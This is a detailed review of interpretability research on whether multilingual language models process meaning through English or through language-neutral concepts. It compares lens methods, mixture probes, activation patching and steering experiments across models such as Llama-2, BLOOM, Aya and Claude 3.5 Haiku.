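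Shared words are a general problem for tests of this kind. To control for them, the researchers compared sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with a logical notation listing who sold what to whom. They swapped the two names in the notation, which made it wrong though it still contained the same words. Hidden states for the sentence were still closer to the correct version, except in BLOOM, where the difference was barely above chance.

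In Python code, the lens often returned English words that fitted the meaning but would have been wrong as code. After a comma in a list of values, the middle layers of Llama-2 favoured "and", as in an English list. Before a function's argument, they favoured the argument's name, such as "end", over the value the program needed. The evidence from arithmetic is less clear. When Llama-3 was about to write a number, the digit and the English number word had similar probabilities until about layer 25, so English did not dominate as it did for Chinese text.

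The researchers found related patterns for images and sounds in models that accept them. In one test with single-colour images, the English word for the colour was the nearest token for more than 20% of image patches in some middle layers. These inputs have no words or grammar for the model to translate word for word, so the results fit a semantic pivot better than a lexical one.

### Changing the shared space

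Similar hidden states might be a by-product of training that has no influence on the output. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues altered Llama-3's hidden states while it continued Spanish or Chinese texts. They computed the difference between the hidden states for the English words "Good" and "Bad" and added it as a steering vector at layer 17. This vector shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as effectively as one made from Spanish or Chinese words, and did little damage to fluency.

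For arithmetic, they steered the model at the plus sign in expressions such as "4=1+3", using the difference between English number words to push the 3 towards 2. At the best steering strength, the model wrote over 90% of the expressions in the form "4=1+2+1". The extra "+1" shows that it continued the sum correctly from the altered number rather than just printing a different digit. In code, a vector made from "start" and "end" made Llama-2 write `range(0, end)` instead of `range(end)` in up to 67% of 159 cases.

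These interventions are good evidence that the models use the shared space, but weaker evidence that English is a pivot. If the direction from "bad" to "good" is the same in every language, a steering vector from any language should work, and that is roughly what happened with Spanish, Chinese and English. A model that relied on English to represent sentiment might have responded better to English steering than to steering in the language of the text. The arithmetic and code experiments used only English words, so they can't show whether English has a special role.

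### Language remains visible in newer models

Later work found both convergence and separation, sometimes in closely related models. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) gave 1,000 questions in each of five languages to Llama-3-8B. In a two-dimensional projection of the hidden states, the languages formed separate clusters in the early layers, shared a common region in the middle and formed separate clusters again at the end. Japanese and Korean never merged completely with the others, while Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout.

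The projection discards most of the dimensions, but a second measurement gave a similar result. Tezuka and Inoue compared each English question's five nearest neighbours among the English questions with its translation's five nearest neighbours in the other language. The overlap peaked in the middle layers. When they switched off the 1,000 neurons that did most to move hidden states towards the shared region, about 0.2% of the total, the gap between translations and unrelated sentences shrank sharply. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

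*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) concludes that they are represented "everywhere". Martins and Dunn computed the mean representation of Portuguese, Spanish and French in Llama 3.2 1B, using 400,000 sentences available in all three languages. In layer 8 of 16, where a language-neutral space should be most apparent, 98–99% of sentences were still nearest to the mean of their own language. A classifier for about 200 languages had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, maximum 1) of 0.91 in the first layer and at least 0.88 in every later layer.

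Martins and Dunn argue that this contradicts the idea of language-neutral middle layers. It contradicts the claim that those layers discard the language, but they could still share meanings, and Martins and Dunn accept that such shared information may exist. In the cat-and-taxes example, all four sentences are also nearest to the mean of their own language, but their meaning parts match perfectly. Martins and Dunn's model is very small, and larger ones might separate languages less, although *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also found separable regions at all layers of Qwen3-8B. Chinese, French, Spanish and German were nearer to English there than Hebrew or Bulgarian were.

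How much of the difference between translations does a small set of language directions explain? Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this in four models, including Qwen3-8B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. For a problem stated in two languages, let v be the difference between its hidden states. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1, the share of v that they capture is

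ρ = ‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

With ten directions, the supposed language subspace contained the smallest share of the change under translation around the middle of each network. The share there was between 24% and 46% on a set of school mathematics problems, so more than half of the change lay outside the subspace. Some of this remainder may not reflect language, since a translation also changes the wording and the number of tokens.

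When Punglia and colleagues removed these directions, a classifier trained on the original states often failed. In three of the four models, its accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% at the layers where the subspace captured least. But a new classifier trained on the edited states still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. Language information is evidently spread over many directions, and a classifier's failure after an edit doesn't mean that the information is gone.

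Estimates of how much languages share inside a model also vary. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models on 5,000 English–Mandarin sentence pairs and found only a small excess of shared concepts. It concluded that sharing between such distant languages depends heavily on training.

### Is English at the centre?

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so finding that Chinese and English hidden states are close doesn't show which language is the pivot. Tezuka and Inoue's description of the shared region as English-centred is an assumption of their method, which defines the region's centre as the average of English and one other language. *MEXA* (2024) also assumes that English is the pivot, and uses closeness to English to estimate how well a model handles other languages. This estimate could work just as well in a shared space with no pivot.

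A fairer test would compare every language with every other. If English were the centre, Czech should be closer to English than to Russian. The results of Libovický and colleagues allow this comparison for layer 8 of two encoders, mBERT and XLM-R. When both directions of retrieval are averaged, English was the best match in mBERT only for German. Czech and Russian matched each other best, as did French and Spanish. In XLM-R, English was the best match for every language except French, but often by less than one percentage point. Related languages seem to matter about as much as English here, though neither model is the kind that produced "flower".

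Similar arrangements of sentences can also arise without a common space. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found that models trained separately, each on one language, arrange sentences similarly, and that a rotation can line up these arrangements. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) therefore distinguishes similar arrangements from shared directions. It tests for shared directions by training a classifier on one language and applying it to another without adjustment. The comparison by Wu and colleagues is stricter than comparing arrangements alone, because it measures translations in the same coordinates, without rotation.

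The evidence so far that the shared space leans towards one language comes from comparing hidden states with tokens, especially in Baichuan-2, and it depends on the logit lens. Researchers can instead compare a hidden state with the typical states of each language, but Bayazit and colleagues point out that a state can lie closest to one language's cluster and still decode to a word from another.

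## Do different probes find the same internal language?

If the English in the middle layers is not just an artifact of the logit lens, other methods of assigning a language to a hidden state should also find it. To test this, Bayazit and colleagues applied three probes to the same hidden states in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The probes disagreed systematically, and the raw logit lens found the most English.

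The researchers used two kinds of prompt. The first was single-word tasks like those in the Llama-2 experiment, for which they knew the answer in every language. The second was ordinary text, which included sentences from a multilingual collection and questions from INCLUDE, a test that covers 44 languages. For ordinary text, they took hidden states from five consecutive positions in the middle of the prompt.

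### How each probe works

In ordinary text the next word could be almost anything, so nobody can simply look up the probabilities of "flower" and "花". The logit lens therefore needs some extra steps:

1. Decode a middle layer's hidden state as usual.
2. Pick a token, and repeat to build a short continuation. The researchers either took the most probable token each time or drew at random from the top tokens that together held 90% of the probability.
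3. Run GlotLID, a program that identifies the language of a text, on the continuation.
4. Keep the scores for the candidate languages and rescale them to add up to 1. With random draws, average over five continuations.

The result is q(ℓ), the estimated probability of each language.

The *tuned lens* uses the same steps but corrects the hidden state first:

softmax( W_U · norm( A_j h + b_j ) )

The matrix A_j and the vector b_j are different for each layer j. Training adjusts them, and leaves the model itself alone, to make the lens's distribution match the model's final one as closely as possible. It minimises

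KL( p_final ‖ p_lens ) = Σ p_final(t) · log( p_final(t) / p_lens(t) ), summed over all tokens t

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Bayazit and colleagues trained their tuned lenses on web text balanced across the 27 languages.

The third probe doesn't decode tokens at all. It comes from *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Shani and Basirat, 2025) and treats the hidden states of each language as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. Together the clouds form a *Gaussian mixture*. Bayazit and colleagues built one for every layer:

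1. Run up to 100 texts per language through the model and collect the hidden states.
2. Find the directions in which these states vary most, using principal component analysis (PCA), and keep just enough of them to cover 98% of the variation.
3. Compute each language's mean μ and its spread S along each direction.
4. For a new state, calculate how likely each cloud is to produce it, and divide by the total.

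In symbols, with N for the Gaussian density,

q(ℓ) = N( h; μ_ℓ, S_ℓ ) / Σ_k N( h; μ_k, S_k ), where k runs over all candidate languages

Suppose there is only one direction, with the English cloud centred on 0 and the Turkish cloud on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A state at 1 is about 55 times as likely under the English cloud, so q(English) is 98%. A state at 2 gets 50% for each language. A state at 100 is far outside both clouds, but the probe would still assign it to Turkish with near certainty. All three probes have this weakness to some extent, because their outputs are limited to a list of languages. A hidden state that belonged to no language would still be assigned one.

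### Four measures

Each probe produces a distribution over languages for every prompt and layer. Bayazit and colleagues summarise these distributions with four measures. *Entropy* is calculated as in the Llama-2 study, but over languages instead of tokens, so it is higher when probability is spread more evenly across languages. *Dominance* is the probability of the most likely language. The *pivot rate* is the share of prompts for which the most likely language differs from the language of the task. *Agreement* is the share of prompts for which two probes have the same most likely language.

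The table applies them to an invented Turkish prompt with four candidate languages.

| Probe | English | Turkish | French | Arabic | Entropy | Dominance | Pivot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.75 bits | 0.5 | yes |
| Mixture probe | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.36 bits | 0.7 | no |

Summing −q · log₂ q over the four languages in the first row gives an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits. The two probes rank different languages first, so this prompt counts as 0 towards agreement.

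The pivot rate is easy to misread because it ignores how far the top language leads the others. A probe that guessed at random among four languages would have a pivot rate of 75%, and with 27 languages it would be 96%. A high pivot rate therefore means little unless dominance is also high. Bayazit and colleagues found that a longer list of candidate languages lowers dominance and raises the pivot rate.

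### What the probes find

On ordinary text, the raw logit lens gives much more probability to English than it does on the word tasks. Scoring may explain part of the difference. The word tasks count only tokens that can begin a correct answer, while GlotLID can count any English continuation, even one that makes no sense in context. For some models, Bayazit and colleagues found the raw lens's continuations hard to interpret.

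With the tuned lens, the prompt's language replaces most of this English. The mixture probe also favours the prompt's language. It differs most from the raw lens between 50% and 75% of the way through the network. At that depth in Llama-3.1, for example, the raw lens still gives a lot of English, while the mixture probe already favours the prompt's language.

The mixture probe's results also differ between models. The accuracy column gives each model's score on INCLUDE, which the researchers used as a rough measure of multilingual ability because developers don't fully disclose their training mixes.

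| Model | Accuracy | What the mixture probe finds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | Dominance drops early and recovers from the middle on; pivots go to English and to other languages |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | One language is clearly ahead at nearly every layer |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | Dominance drops early and recovers; pivots to English rise sharply for a while |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Dominance stays low until the late layers; almost all pivots go to languages other than English |

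The Apertus result is weak evidence of a pivot language other than English. The INCLUDE prompts are in ten languages, none of them English, and English is an eleventh candidate. A probe that guessed at random would therefore make nine pivots to other languages for every pivot to English. Dominance in Apertus is also low through most of the network, so many of these pivots could be ties resolved to the wrong language. The conclusion that English plays little part in Apertus is better supported, because the raw lens also detects little English there.

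OLMo-2's hidden states stay separated by language and never go through the mixed phase seen in Llama-2 and Aya-23. Bayazit and colleagues therefore conclude that multilingual ability alone can't predict the pattern across a model's layers.

The subject of the questions, from science to the arts, made little difference, and neither did instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The researchers had expected instruction tuning to push models towards English, because instruction data is often less multilingual than the original training text, but they found no systematic shift. Its effects were much smaller than the changes during the original training. Agreement between the lens and the mixture probe stayed low throughout the original training in both OLMo-2 and Apertus.

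### How one state can give two answers

A hidden state can lie in the French region and decode to English because the two probes use different parts of it. In an invented model with three dimensions, the token "flower" is (1, 0, 0) and "fleur" is (0, 1, 0). The third dimension marks the language of the prompt and affects neither token's score. States from English prompts average (3, 1, −5), and states from French prompts average (3, 2, 5).

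For the state (3, 2, 4), the lens scores "flower" 3 and "fleur" 2, which gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. The mixture probe assigns the state to French, because the state is 1 unit from the French mean and about 9 from the English mean. Changing the 4 to −4 would flip the mixture probe's answer to English but leave the lens's output unchanged.

Real hidden states have plenty of room for this, as the low token energy in Llama-2's English phase shows.

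The example also shows a bias built into the mixture probe, because its clouds come from states labelled with the language of the *input*. Suppose a model turned every French sentence into English internally but kept a marker recording that the input was French. The French cloud would then consist of English-like states with a French marker, and the probe would correctly assign new ones to French, the input language, without detecting the English pivot.

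The mixture probe is therefore a poor tool for ruling out an English pivot. But the pivots to English it occasionally detects in Llama-2 and Aya-23 are more convincing than those the raw lens detects, because the mixture probe's construction biases it toward the prompt's language.

### Should the lens be trained?

The raw lens and the tuned lens both decode tokens, yet they disagree about English. There are serious objections to both.

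The raw lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* shows that hidden states vary along increasingly different directions as layers get further apart, and that these directions often change sharply at the final layer. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the raw lens's top token was often the input token.

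Even where the raw lens seems to work, it favours some tokens over others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average distribution differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the final outputs of a very small Pythia model and a much larger one differed by only 0.0068 bits. If the favoured tokens are mainly English, which is plausible for Llama-2 because its vocabulary has few Chinese tokens, the raw lens could exaggerate the prominence of English. But the 4 to 5 bits measure bias across the whole vocabulary, so we can't tell from them how much of it favours any one language.

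A general bias towards English tokens can't easily explain the "flower" result, because it would produce common English words for every prompt, whereas Wendler and colleagues found the English word with the right meaning. But once a middle layer represents the concept, such a bias could still determine whether "flower" or "花" gets the higher probability. The raw lens is therefore better evidence that the layer contains the meaning than that English is the dominant language there.

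Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because it can hide a real lean towards English in a middle layer. Suppose one part of the layer's representation encodes the concept of a flower, leaning towards English, and another part indicates that the answer should be in Chinese. The tuned lens's matrix can learn to combine the two parts and favour "花". Doing so improves its training score, since the model will eventually output "花".

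Recent work supports this worry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, reports that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) likewise reports that the tuned lens tends to jump to the final answer on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. Both draw on the same earlier study, so they count as one piece of evidence.

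The tuned lens paper shows that the directions with the most influence on the lens also tend to matter for the model's output. This supports the lens but doesn't answer Wendler's objection, because information about the target language also matters for the output, and the lens could use that information to replace English with Chinese.

Finding English in the middle of a Chinese task with a tuned lens would be strong evidence of a pivot, because the lens's training works against that result. Finding none, as Bayazit and colleagues mostly did, is weak evidence either way. They also suspect that the tuned lens partly skews the evidence towards the final language.

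*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* also describes an alternative, the *Jacobian lens*. It interprets a hidden state by how small changes to that state would affect the output, averaged over about a thousand prompts. It is not trained to imitate the final prediction, so the objection to the tuned lens does not apply to it.

### Two studies can mean different things by "logit lens"

Results from the raw lens also depend on small choices. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) omits the rescaling step before the unembedding matrix, sums the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages, and applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. Without rescaling, the length of the hidden-state vector affects how concentrated the lens's probabilities are. The threshold can also remove a language that is present at low probability. Curves from this study therefore aren't directly comparable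 with those from Wendler and colleagues.

The lens can also fail to distinguish languages that share characters. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied it to models reasoning in Japanese, but many Japanese tokens could not be told apart from Chinese ones, so the study reports only English against non-English. One of its models, Qwen-3, comes from a Chinese developer. If Qwen-3 used Chinese as an intermediate language when reasoning in Japanese, this measurement would not show it.

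### Where the mixture probe goes wrong

Shani and Basirat designed the mixture probe to avoid the problems of the logit lens. They used 100 sentences in each of nine languages and two models with 24 layers, mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and BLOOM (1.7 billion). Their *dominance score* for a language T is the average probability that the probe gives to T when the model reads the other languages:

D(T) = average of q(T) over tokens of every language except T

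This measure differs from the dominance measure of Bayazit and colleagues, which is the highest probability for any language. If English were a pivot, its score should stand out, but it didn't. In layers 3–14 of mGPT and 5–18 of BLOOM, most languages scored about 0.1, and outside those layers the scores were mostly near zero. In the middle layers, the probe classified less than 5% of any other language's tokens as English. Shani and Basirat conclude that the models form a shared space without a single dominant language.

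The tokens that did move were often ones that two languages share, and this kind of overlap doesn't require a pivot. Punctuation and proper names were the largest groups among the tokens most strongly assigned to another language. For English and French, the nouns were mainly cognates such as "decade" and "décennie" or borrowed words such as "club".

Three reasons call for caution about the conclusion. First, the models are an odd choice for testing an English pivot. BLOOM's training text is only about 30% English, so even the dominant-language hypothesis predicts a weak pivot or none. English and Russian are both prominent in mGPT's training text, but the study did not include Russian among its nine languages, so it could not have found a Russian pivot.

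Second, Hindi was the language that stood out, with scores of up to 0.20 in mGPT and 0.14 in BLOOM. The probe classified about 35% of the Czech tokens in mGPT as Hindi. Shani and Basirat suggest that Devanagari punctuation or how the models tokenize Hindi may be responsible. Few people would conclude from these results that mGPT thinks in Hindi, and probe results that point to English should be treated with the same caution.

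Third, a score of 0.1 is about what a probe would produce if it couldn't tell the languages apart, since an equal split among nine languages gives each 0.11. The score could mean that the languages really mix in the middle layers, or that the probe had lost the information it needed.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) gives good evidence for the second explanation. It examines 21 models, including BLOOM, and traces the problem to the PCA step. PCA ranks directions by how much the states vary along them, which may not match how much information about language they carry. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the BLOOM models with at least a billion parameters, two directions covered 98% of the variation at the layer with the most sharing by the mixture measure. The probe discarded the rest, up to several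 thousand directions.

They then trained classifiers to identify the language from the directions that PCA kept and from those it discarded. At the layers with high mixture scores, accuracy was no better than chance with the kept directions but 96–99% with the discarded ones. The languages were therefore still distinct at these layers, but the information that separated them was in the directions that the probe ignored. This would also fit Shani and Basirat's BLOOM results, where the score for Arabic jumps from 0.00 at layer 4 to 0.10 at layer 5 and falls back to 0.00 at layer 19.

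The mixture measure can also underestimate sharing. It detected almost none in XGLM, a multilingual model whose variation is spread over thousands of directions. Yet XGLM transferred skills from English to other languages nearly as well as the largest BLOOM model in the comparison. Holmström and colleagues recommend checking whether a token's five nearest neighbours include other languages, using the full hidden state. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer, compared with 0.52 for the mixture measure. It shows how much languages mix but doesn't identify a pivot.

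Bayazit and colleagues used the same 98% cut. Holmström and colleagues didn't test Llama-2, Aya-23, Apertus or OLMo-2, so nobody has shown that the artefact affects those results. But we would expect the early drop in dominance in Llama-2 and Aya-23 if PCA had removed the language information at those layers. Counting the directions that survive the cut at each layer would be an easy way to check.

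The failure of one probe doesn't mean there is no shared space. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used a separately trained network to break the model's computation into interpretable features. It also found that languages converge in the middle layers, regardless of how much English the training data contained.

### What the comparison can't settle

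The main comparison by Bayazit and colleagues covers models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. It includes 27 languages, none of them very rare, and leaves out code and mathematics. Only the mixture probe in the study uses the position of hidden states, so the contrast between position and decoding could partly reflect that probe's flaws.

A more basic problem is that the study has no ground truth, so it can show that the probes disagree but not which is right. It also has no causal tests, such as copying hidden states between runs as Qian and Scherrer did. Such tests can show whether the model uses the English that a lens finds.

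## Does the model compute in English or in concepts shared by all languages?

Researchers have reached different conclusions by changing the hidden states of multilingual models and observing how the output responds. Dumas and colleagues argue that the models use concepts shared by all languages, while Schut and colleagues argue that the main steps that determine the output happen in a space close to English.

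### Swapping hidden states between two translations

Dumas and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Their *source* prompt asks Llama-2-7B to translate the concept BOOK from German to Italian. Their *target* prompt asks it to translate LEMON from French to Chinese. After five solved examples, the two prompts end like this, with the correct answers on the right:

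```
Source prompt:   Deutsch: "Buch" - Italiano: "      (libro)
Target prompt:   Français: "citron" - 中文: "        (柠檬)
```

The researchers took the hidden state after a given layer at the last quotation mark of the source prompt and copied it over the state at the same place in the target prompt. The remaining layers then ran as usual, and they could still get information from the French word "citron" because the researchers had changed only one position.

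The answer depended on which layer the copied state came from:

| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | LEMON | Chinese |
| 12–16 | limone | LEMON | Italian |
| 17–31 | libro | BOOK | Italian |

These are the typical results over 200 pairs of prompts. Up to layer 11, the copy makes no difference, so the state at the quotation mark contains nothing specific to the translation yet. From layer 12, the state contains the output language, so the model answers in Italian but still takes the concept from "citron" in the target prompt. From about layer 16, the state also contains the concept, so the copy changes both the language and the concept of the answer.

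"Limone" is the most informative of the three answers because it isn't the expected answer to either prompt. The model combined the concept from one prompt with the language from the other, which is possible only if the language can change while the concept stays the same.

To check the early layers, Dumas and colleagues copied states from prompts that paired random words in random languages, which made the task impossible. Accuracy did not fall as long as the states came from layer 11 or earlier. States from a prompt without examples did reduce accuracy, starting at layer 4. The researchers think that the early state mainly marks where the translation should go. For the late layers, they copied the source state into a prompt that only repeats words. The model could produce the Italian word for the source concept from layer 16 on.

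This order helps to explain the "flower" result, in which the English word becomes probable around the middle of Llama-2's network. If the 7-billion-parameter model handles "fleur" as it handles "citron", its hidden state already specifies Chinese as the output language by then, even though the English word is probable.

The order may not hold for every model or task. The "limone" stage was less pronounced in Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5, which suggests that these models compute the language and the concept at about the same time. Dumas and colleagues also note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order when models recall facts.

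### Averaging a concept over five languages

The swap shows that the output language is separate from the concept, but the concept could still be tied to the *input* language. The model might have a LEMON concept specific to French and a separate mechanism for turning French concepts into Chinese words.

Dumas and colleagues tested this in a second experiment. Instead of replacing the state at the quotation mark, they replaced the state at the last token of "citron", where the model should store the concept, at a chosen layer and every later one. With states from a single German-to-Italian prompt, the model wrote the Chinese word for BOOK as long as the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier. Starting later is too late because the concept of a lemon has already reached the position that produces the answer.

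They then used the average of five source states, all for BOOK:

h = ( h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ + h₅ ) / 5

The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, each paired with a different output language. If each language had its own version of the concept BOOK, blending those versions should make the translation worse.

The model gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability with the average than with a single source state. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, since some languages may lead the model to a poor representation of BOOK and the others outweigh them. Averaging over five sets of examples in the *same* language pair brought no such gain, so the benefit came from the additional languages. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama-2-70B and the deliberately multilingual Aya-23-8B.

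This design has a weakness. One of the five input languages was Chinese, which was also the language of the answer. The average therefore included a state for the Chinese word the model was supposed to write, and the model might have recovered the word from that state without using a shared concept. Körner and colleagues avoided this problem in their version of the experiment by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of their averages. For most language pairs, the resulting translations are still at least as accurate as those from ordinary prompting.

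A third experiment by Dumas and colleagues also avoids this problem, at least for English. They asked Llama-2-7B to write an English definition of a word, but replaced the word's hidden states with averages from prompts that contained no English. A separate sentence-similarity model rated these definitions about as close to dictionary definitions as those Llama-2-7B wrote when given the English word itself, or slightly closer. Definitions are several words long, so the averaged states can evidently support more than the choice of a single token.

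These results are good evidence against separate concepts for each language, but much weaker evidence against an English pivot. If the model turned every non-English word into an English one, the states for "Buch", "libro" and "книга" would all contain something like "book", and so would their average. A pivot through English words would therefore pass the averaging test as easily as a language-neutral concept.

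### What does averaging improve?

Körner and colleagues also asked what the improvement consists of. They repeated the experiment at many points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages. The test used 398 nouns that people had translated into all the test languages. They compared whole words rather than only first tokens, because a correct first token can lead to the wrong word, as when "organ" turns into "organizer". Native speakers then hand-labelled all the model's answers in English and Chinese, and its answers for 111 concepts in Russian.

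Near misses were more common than completely wrong answers. The researchers' labels for them include broader terms ("drink" for "liquor"), members of the same category ("dress" for "skirt"), and related ideas ("arrow" for "archer"). Terms were more often too broad than too narrow. An averaged state can therefore carry part of a meaning even when the model doesn't produce the right word.

Some of the apparent gains in accuracy came from the model choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word, or translating a word it had previously copied, rather than from better translation. The intervention changed its translation of "avocat" from "avocado" to "attorney". The model normally translated the Spanish "mañana", which means both morning and tomorrow, as "morning", but wrote "tomorrow" after the intervention. It had copied the French "tour" into English unchanged, and the intervention made it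 write "tower". Körner and colleagues explain that an ambiguity in one language disappears when the average includes many others, which leaves the sense that most of them share.

This objection affects how we should interpret the improvement from averaging, but not the more important finding that averaging does not ruin the translation. The copying problem hardly arises in the French-to-Chinese experiment, because the two languages don't have words with the same spelling. A change of sense probably does account for part of the gain there, but that is much the same as the majority vote that Dumas and colleagues proposed, and it only works if the states for different languages are similar enough to be averaged.

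Averaging caused more errors than it fixed when the model translated the rarest words from French and Spanish into English. Körner and colleagues suspect that the model's representations of rare words don't line up well across languages. Dumas and colleagues used 200 common words for things that are easy to picture, so they may have tested the concepts that languages are most likely to share.

English made up half of EuroLLM's training text for most of its training, far more than any other language. The EuroLLM study compared two kinds of replacement states, an average over languages other than English and states from English alone, taken from prompts in which the model had to copy an English word. When the answer had to be in English, the English-only states worked best at first. When it had to be in Chinese or Russian, they worked no better than the average, and sometimes worse.

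If EuroLLM worked in English internally, English states should have worked best for every output language. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the average combines at least 30 language pairs, and averaging over languages helps by itself. Copying prompts may also be a poor source of meaning, since Feucht and colleagues found that models can copy words without using their meaning. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model needs English to translate between languages.

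### English on the way to a French sentence

Schut and colleagues looked at whole sentences instead of single words. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly. The logit lens showed the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but it showed no English word for "du" or "le".

In a Dutch example, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote "kweken" ("to grow or cultivate"). The model may plan words ahead in English, as the researchers suggest, but the prompt, "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own"), already contained the idea of growing.

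To measure how common this is, the researchers had each of four models generate 720 sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For every generated word, they listed the English words that the lens decoded from the model's intermediate layers. GPT-4o picked the best match from the list and rated it from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (an exact translation). The researchers counted a rating of 4 or 5 as "routing through English". They checked 100 of the ratings themselves.

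The table shows each model's results for Mandarin, the number of languages it officially covers, and the average number of tokens it needs for a Mandarin word in the study's vocabulary.

| Model | Official languages | Tokens per Mandarin word | Mandarin words routed through English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 1.41 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 3.52 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 1.80 | 55% |
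| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 1.47 | 41% |

Averaged over the four languages, the rate was 68% for Mixtral and 55% for Llama. The ranking fits the idea that models trained on more languages rely less on English, though comparing four models that differ in many other ways can't establish this. Schut and colleagues also suggest that larger models need English less. Aya doesn't fit that pattern, because it has half as many parameters as Llama and the lowest rate of all.

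Tokenization can't be the main cause of routing here, because Mandarin has the highest rate even though Gemma needs the fewest tokens for it. Wendler and colleagues had proposed tokenization as a partial explanation for Llama-2's reliance on English, since the model has no single tokens for most foreign words. Official support for a language doesn't seem to reduce routing either. Llama's rates were 57% for French and 58% for German, which Meta lists as supported, and 51% for Dutch and 55% for Mandarin, which it doesn't.

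The models routed nouns and verbs through English far more often than function words. In Aya and Llama, prepositions and determiners rarely had an English counterpart in the middle layers. One explanation is that function words depend on the grammar of the output language. For example, the choice between "le" and "la" depends on the gender of the French noun, which the English "the" doesn't indicate. If the models wrote an English sentence internally and then translated it, they should have produced the English function words too. The results therefore contradict this strong version of "thinking in English", even though they come from the study that argues most directly for it.

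The routing rates are probably somewhat too high. In Llama, a word counts as routed through English if the English word or a close synonym appears at just one of 80 layers. The instructions for GPT-4o give "how" a 4 as a match for the Dutch "waarop", which means "on which". The rates also include words such as "water" that are the same in both languages, although the charts show these separately. There is no comparison with other languages, such as how often a German word appears on the way to a Dutch one, which would be a good check on whether English is special.

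A side finding suggests that the middle layers differ between languages. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote Dutch, the rate of vulgar words in the lens's output was 18%, compared with 6% for English, and some of these words were Dutch. Schut and colleagues point out that Meta had trained the model for safety in English, French and German but not in Dutch. This can't fully explain the difference, because the safety training also left out Mandarin, where the rate was only 7%.

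### Steering with English words

The lens can't show whether the English words have any influence on the output, so Schut and colleagues also used steering vectors. They built one for each of 72 words, such as "animal", from sentences in each language:

v(animal) = average state for sentences with "animal" − average state for other sentences

Each word had its own ten prompts, which it could complete but so could quite different words, such as "They adopted a" for "animal". The researchers added the vector to the model's hidden states as the model continued each prompt, along with a second vector that pushed it towards the desired language. They counted an attempt as a success if the continuation included the target word and didn't collapse into repetition.

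English vectors generally worked best, even when both the prompt and the output were in another language. For example, a vector from English sentences was better than one from Dutch sentences at making a model write about animals in Dutch, and it worked at more layers. The researchers conclude that the models don't have a universal concept space, because vectors from every language should work equally well in such a space.

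We can make this argument more precise with the additive picture that Dumas and colleagues use. If each hidden state is the sum of a concept and a language part, a steering vector from Dutch sentences is

[ z(animal) + z(Dutch) ] − [ z(other) + z(Dutch) ] = z(animal) − z(other)

The Dutch part cancels out, as does the English part, so the two vectors should be identical and have a cosine of 1. But the cosine between vectors for the same topic in different languages was about 0.8. Suppose each vector consists of a common part and an unrelated remainder, with each part the same size in both languages. A cosine of 0.8 then means that the common part makes up 80% of the squared length.

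A further experiment used facts. The researchers took the hidden states for the same question in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in Dutch and in English, and mixed them in varying proportions:

α · h("hoofdstad van Canada") + (1 − α) · h("capital of Canada")

If both states contain the same fact plus a language part, every mixture should still lead to Ottawa. The results roughly matched this prediction. Accuracy generally stayed between the model's accuracy in the two languages, while the language of the answer changed, with a preference for English in all four models. Schut and colleagues interpret this preference as a sign of an English-centred space, but they also conclude that facts in different languages probably have a common representation. Dumas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about words.

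### Shared features in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They split the model's internal activity into *features*, components that each respond to a recognisable idea, and traced how these features influence each other and the output. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

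According to Anthropic, the same core features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and together they activated features for largeness. Other features represented the language of the prompt and determined the language of the answer. Features specific to one language tended to be near the input and the output, and shared features in the middle layers.

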